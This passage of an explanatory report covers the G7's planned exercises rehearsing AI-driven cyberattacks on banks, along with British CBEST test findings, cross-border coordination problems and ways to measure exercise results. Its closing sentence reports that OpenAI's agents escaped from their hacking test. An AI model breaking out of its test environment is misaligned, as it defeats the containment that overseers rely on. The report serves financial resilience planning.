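CSIS says the game demonstrated how effective a trained agent can be at "mimicking Beijing", but it couldn't have, because nobody knows what Beijing would have done in the same crisis. CSIS could test the claim by training a version of the agent only on operations from before 2024, then checking how well it predicts the targets Chinese hackers chose afterwards. It could also have specialists on the Chinese military play the same crisis against the same American moves. If their choices differed greatly from Red Kraken's, members of Congress would have reason to be cautious about the game's lessons.

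## The G7 plan to rehearse AI attacks on banks and the record of financial exercises

RAND and CSIS asked their players to defend one country, but an attacker who finds a flaw in widely used banking software can exploit it in several countries on the same day. In October 2026 the finance ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed to rehearse their response to attacks that use AI. Finance has more experience with such exercises than most industries. British regulators have arranged test attacks on financial firms' live systems, with the firms' knowledge, for more than ten years.

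### What the finance ministers agreed

The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October, around the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The next day Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told reporters that they had approved tabletop exercises on the most advanced AI models, an idea their deputies had already discussed. The exercises will simulate AI-driven attacks and test how financial authorities respond, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026). A Japanese finance ministry official said the authorities would use the results to check their procedures and revise their crisis manuals.

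The official statement is vaguer than Katayama's account. In the passage quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, the French presidency wrote that ministers had discussed how frontier models affect cyber risk in finance and how to strengthen "collective preparedness", without mentioning exercises. The Italian news agency took this as partial confirmation of a Financial Times report. Katayama's account is probably right, since it matches that report, but other governments may not feel bound by what one minister told journalists.

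The agency also described the exercises as a way to assess how dangerous AI agents are, but that would require testing the agents themselves.

Finance ministries and central banks would take part, and private financial firms might join if the scenario required it. According to InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026), the simulated incidents could affect banks and essential payment services, but the organisers had not published the exercises' scenarios, dates or length. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) also reported on 17 October that officials had announced no date. The United States takes over the G7 presidency from France in 2027, so the US Treasury may organise the first exercise.

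The announced participants do not include AI developers or the companies that supply banks with software. This omission is strange, because the G7's leaders had called in June for regulators, banks and technology companies to share information about frontier AI, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). Usually only a supplier can fix a flaw in its product, and if attackers use a closed AI model, its developer can cut off their accounts. Without these companies, the participants will have to guess how long a fix or a cutoff would take.

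The G7's position has changed quickly. In September 2025 the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises the ministers, encouraged governments to monitor AI and address the risks it might pose. By May 2026 the ministers were considering Anthropic's Mythos model, and they agreed to share more information and identify best practices, according to Katayama's remarks in the Financial Services Agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026). They approved the exercises five months later.

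### Why one flaw can stop many banks

Banks often buy the same software, rent computers from the same cloud companies and send payments through the same networks. A flaw in any of these can expose all the banks that depend on it.

Suppose each of ten banks has a 2 percent chance of a severe outage in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that five or more banks have one in the same year is less than one in a million. But if the only cause is a flaw in software that all ten use, they all have an outage together about once every 50 years. Each bank's risk is 2 percent in both cases, so a bank that examines only itself will not see the difference.

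Ten outages at once are also much worse than ten spread over several years. When one bank fails to send its payments, the others can usually wait or lend to one another. But if ten fail together, each waits for money from the rest, and all of them call the same supplier and try to hire the same few specialists.

AI makes this more likely in two ways. An attacker can have many agents adapt one attack to many banks' networks at the same time, while a human team might have had to do so one by one. Suppliers also have less time to react. Colliander cites an IMF finding that in more than 70 percent of cases in 2026, suppliers had barely managed to fix a flaw before attackers exploited it, 20 percentage points more than the year before. This figure presumably covers only the flaws that attackers exploited, not all flaws.

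Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors threats to the financial system. In an August letter to finance ministers, he called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" and asked banks and their technology providers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). South Korea has already had a wave of attacks on large banks, including Shinhan Bank and KB Kookmin Bank. The attackers reportedly used advanced AI tools and exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people. The data theft is serious for those customers, but the banks kept operating, so the attacks did not cause the kind of disruption Bailey described.

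### What only a cross-border exercise can test

A national exercise can show whether a regulator is able to reach its own banks quickly, but it reveals little about whether the regulator can reach its counterparts abroad. At eight on a summer morning in Tokyo, it is midnight in London and seven in the evening in Washington. If a Japanese bank discovers the flaw then, someone with the right phone numbers has to wake British officials and call American ones back to work.

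The regulators may then disagree. For example, if a bank has large operations in Tokyo and London, Japan's regulator might want it to disconnect the faulty software immediately, while Britain's might want it to keep processing payments until the end of the day. The bank cannot do both if the two offices share one system. The Japanese regulator may also hold evidence that would help the British regulator, such as records from inside the bank, but be unsure whether the law allows it to share that evidence.

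The timing of public statements also matters. A government that warns its citizens about the flaw may reassure them, but it also tells other attackers where to look, possibly before banks in the other six countries have protected themselves.

After an attack, other banks must decide when it is safe to reconnect to the victim. If German banks accept a report from the victim's own security team and Canadian banks insist on an independent one, payments may resume with one country days before the other. The G7 Cyber Expert Group published best practices on reconnection in 2025, and an exercise would show whether the seven countries interpret them the same way.

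The G7 Cyber Expert Group has already simulated a large attack on all seven countries, in an exercise it completed on 18 May 2026. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market regulators took part. The group used the exercise to test improvements identified through earlier simulations and workshops, according to its press release, *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). It held a similar exercise in 2024 and has adopted a long-term strategy to hold exercises more often and more consistently.

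Returning to earlier findings is what a good exercise programme should do, but the group published no results. It announced that the exercise had "successfully concluded", but not how long it took to alert all seven countries, which improvements worked or what still needs fixing. The Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) appeared on 31 July, more than ten weeks after the event, so the group had time to prepare a few figures. The group's description also doesn't mention AI, so this exercise should not count as the first of those Katayama announced.

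### What attacks on live bank systems keep finding

Britain's financial regulators run a programme called CBEST, in which testers study how real attackers operate and then imitate them against a firm's live systems. The regulators use it for firms whose failure could harm the wider financial system. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, a report on that year's findings, lists banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run financial markets' shared infrastructure among the participants.

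CBEST tests the firm's real network, whether the firm notices the intruder, and how it responds. But testers cannot risk stopping customers' payments, so they may have to hold back at the point where a real attacker would do the most damage.

Until 2023 the regulators shared the results only with the firms that took part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings*. They now publish the main themes every year so that other firms can look for the same weaknesses, as the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* explains.

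The 2024 report found continued gaps in firms' basic defences, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024*. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* highlights that firms were poor at installing software updates and at controlling who could log in to what. Small businesses have to do both to meet Cyber Essentials. If some of the most closely supervised firms in the country still struggle with them after a decade of tests, a lack of advice is unlikely to be the main cause.

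The reports combine findings from many firms, so a finding that recurs each year does not show that firms ignore their results. If regulators test a new group of ten firms each year, and six in each group are slow to install updates, every report will contain that finding even if each slow firm fixes the problem the day after its test. Someone has to test the same firm again to learn whether it has improved.

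There is some evidence that repairs are often too narrow. Rowe's *Bank of England on cyber defences* quotes a CBEST report in which the regulators warned that a quick fix "often leaves underlying weaknesses unaddressed". For example, testers might get in through a server that has missed two years of updates, and the firm might update it within a day and mark the problem as solved. But if the server was out of date because nobody had a complete list of the firm's servers, there may be 30 more like it. The firm would pass a second test of the same server, but testers who started somewhere else might get in just as easily.

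Supervisors may know which firms made lasting repairs. Without identifying any firm, they could publish the share of serious weaknesses found in one test that were still there at the firm's next test. A fall in that share from 40 to 10 percent over several years would be good evidence that the tests lead to repairs. A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026) notes that the latest CBEST report adds no new regulatory expectations, so it puts no new pressure on firms that have delayed repairs.

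The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial firms to undergo similar tests, with attacks on their live systems, at least once every three years. DORA also sets wider requirements, which many Swedish firms do not meet. Sweden's regulator, Finansinspektionen, surveyed 50 banks, insurers, payment companies and trading venues. In May 2026 it reported problems including gaps in their plans for keeping services running, managing a crisis and recovering afterwards. On 29 September it said it would visit firms' offices as part of a closer examination of how they protect themselves against advanced AI.

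These findings suggest that G7 regulators could start by reading banks' recovery plans, which takes little effort and can reveal plans that are missing or inadequate. An exercise is more useful for finding out whether a plan that looks adequate works, so ministers will learn less from one if nobody has checked the plans beforehand.

Recovery is becoming more important. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in October that banks could no longer assume their defences would hold against AI-driven attacks, and the Bank is working with them on thorough recovery plans. Tabletop exercises are a poor test of these plans. A bank learns more by rebuilding its payment system from backups over a weekend, because it can measure how many hours the work took and how many transactions were missing.

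### Whether practice improves performance

Exercises clearly reveal problems, but it is harder to show that practice makes organisations perform better in a later attack. The G7 released no measurements from its May exercise. The British regulators did not design CBEST as an experiment, and its reports cover only firms that have taken the test, so there is no untested group for comparison. Marsh McLennan compared firms that hold regular drills with firms that don't, but firms that choose to drill may differ from the others in ways that explain the result.

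Regulators could run a fair comparison without denying any bank an exercise. If 40 banks were due to take part over two years, the regulator could draw lots to choose 20 for the first year. All 40 would then face the same surprise test before the other 20 had their exercise. Random selection should spread careful banks fairly evenly across the two groups, so a large difference in results would probably be due to the exercise.

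Even this study might not settle the question. If 12 of the 20 practised banks contained the attack in time, compared with eight of the others, the difference could still be due to chance. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about a third of the time even if practice had no effect. Several countries would have to combine their results, which the G7 is in a good position to organise.

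### What a measurable exercise would look like

Without such a study, organisers can still check whether each problem they found has gone away. Kathy Hsu proposed a way to do this in *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, a FedScoop opinion article from 20 October 2026. She wants government agencies and critical infrastructure operators to hold joint exercises and agree beforehand on what counts as success. Otherwise one team may count an alert as a success while another expects someone to have investigated it and stopped the intruder.

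Hsu proposes that organisers record how long each decision took, whether the response stopped the attacker, how it affected the service and whether partners received usable evidence. Each delay should lead to a specific correction assigned to a named person. Reports should also state which systems the exercise left out. She notes that the FBI wants to cut the time between detecting a threat and warning the victim from days to hours, and from hours to minutes. A faster warning does little good if the bank then takes days to find someone with the authority to act on it.

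Under her approach, a G7 exercise might simulate an intruder who breaks into a bank in one country through software that banks in a second country also use, and who reaches the second country six hours later. The organisers would agree that the exercise succeeds only if a usable warning arrives there before the intruder does. A usable warning would include the software version and the technical traces the other banks should look for. The organisers would run the exercise once, allow six months for repairs and then run it again.

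| Stage | First run | Repeat run |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's first move to detection | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Detection to a decision to disconnect | 3 hours | 40 minutes |
| Decision to a usable warning abroad | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Total | 12 hours | 5 hours 40 minutes |

The first run missed the deadline by six hours, and the second met it with 20 minutes to spare. Better detection saved only one hour, while faster decisions and warnings saved more than five. A bank that had spent its whole budget on detection software might have cut the first run's five hours of detection to almost nothing and still missed the deadline, because the other two stages took seven hours together.

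Suppose the first run also produced 20 findings, and after six months the participants report that they have closed 16, or 80 percent. As Hsu points out, completing a repair does not prove that the defence improved. If testers recheck all 16 and can still exploit four, only 12 of the 20, or 60 percent, have been fixed. The organisers should also look at which findings are still open. Eight unresolved findings about outdated phone lists would matter less than one that lets an intruder into the payment system.

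Participants can look better prepared than they are when an exercise is repeated, because they may remember how the intruder got in last time. The organisers should therefore change the intruder's route while keeping the difficulty about the same, and perhaps start on a Sunday. They should also include several banks, because one bank's result may depend on who is on duty.

Hsu recommends tabletop exercises to settle who is responsible for what, followed by hands-on tests of the response. The G7 has announced only tabletop exercises. These could measure the second and third stages reasonably well if participants had to make real phone calls and write real warnings, but not detection, because the organisers would have to tell participants that someone had noticed the intruder.

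The deadline will also shorten as attackers get faster. If AI agents cut the intruder's time from six hours to three before the exercise is repeated, the participants would fail despite having halved their own time. The organisers could report the result against both deadlines to show ministers that the banks had become faster but were still slower than the attackers.

Using AI as the attacker is one way to keep the deadline realistic. Japan's financial regulator is considering using advanced models in response drills at financial firms, according to Adnkronos' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026). Such a drill could measure how quickly a current model moves through a bank's network, which a scenario writer can only estimate. OpenAI's agents escaped from their hacking test in July, so the regulator would be wise to start with an isolated copy of the bank's systems,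 with no connection to customers' accounts or other banks.
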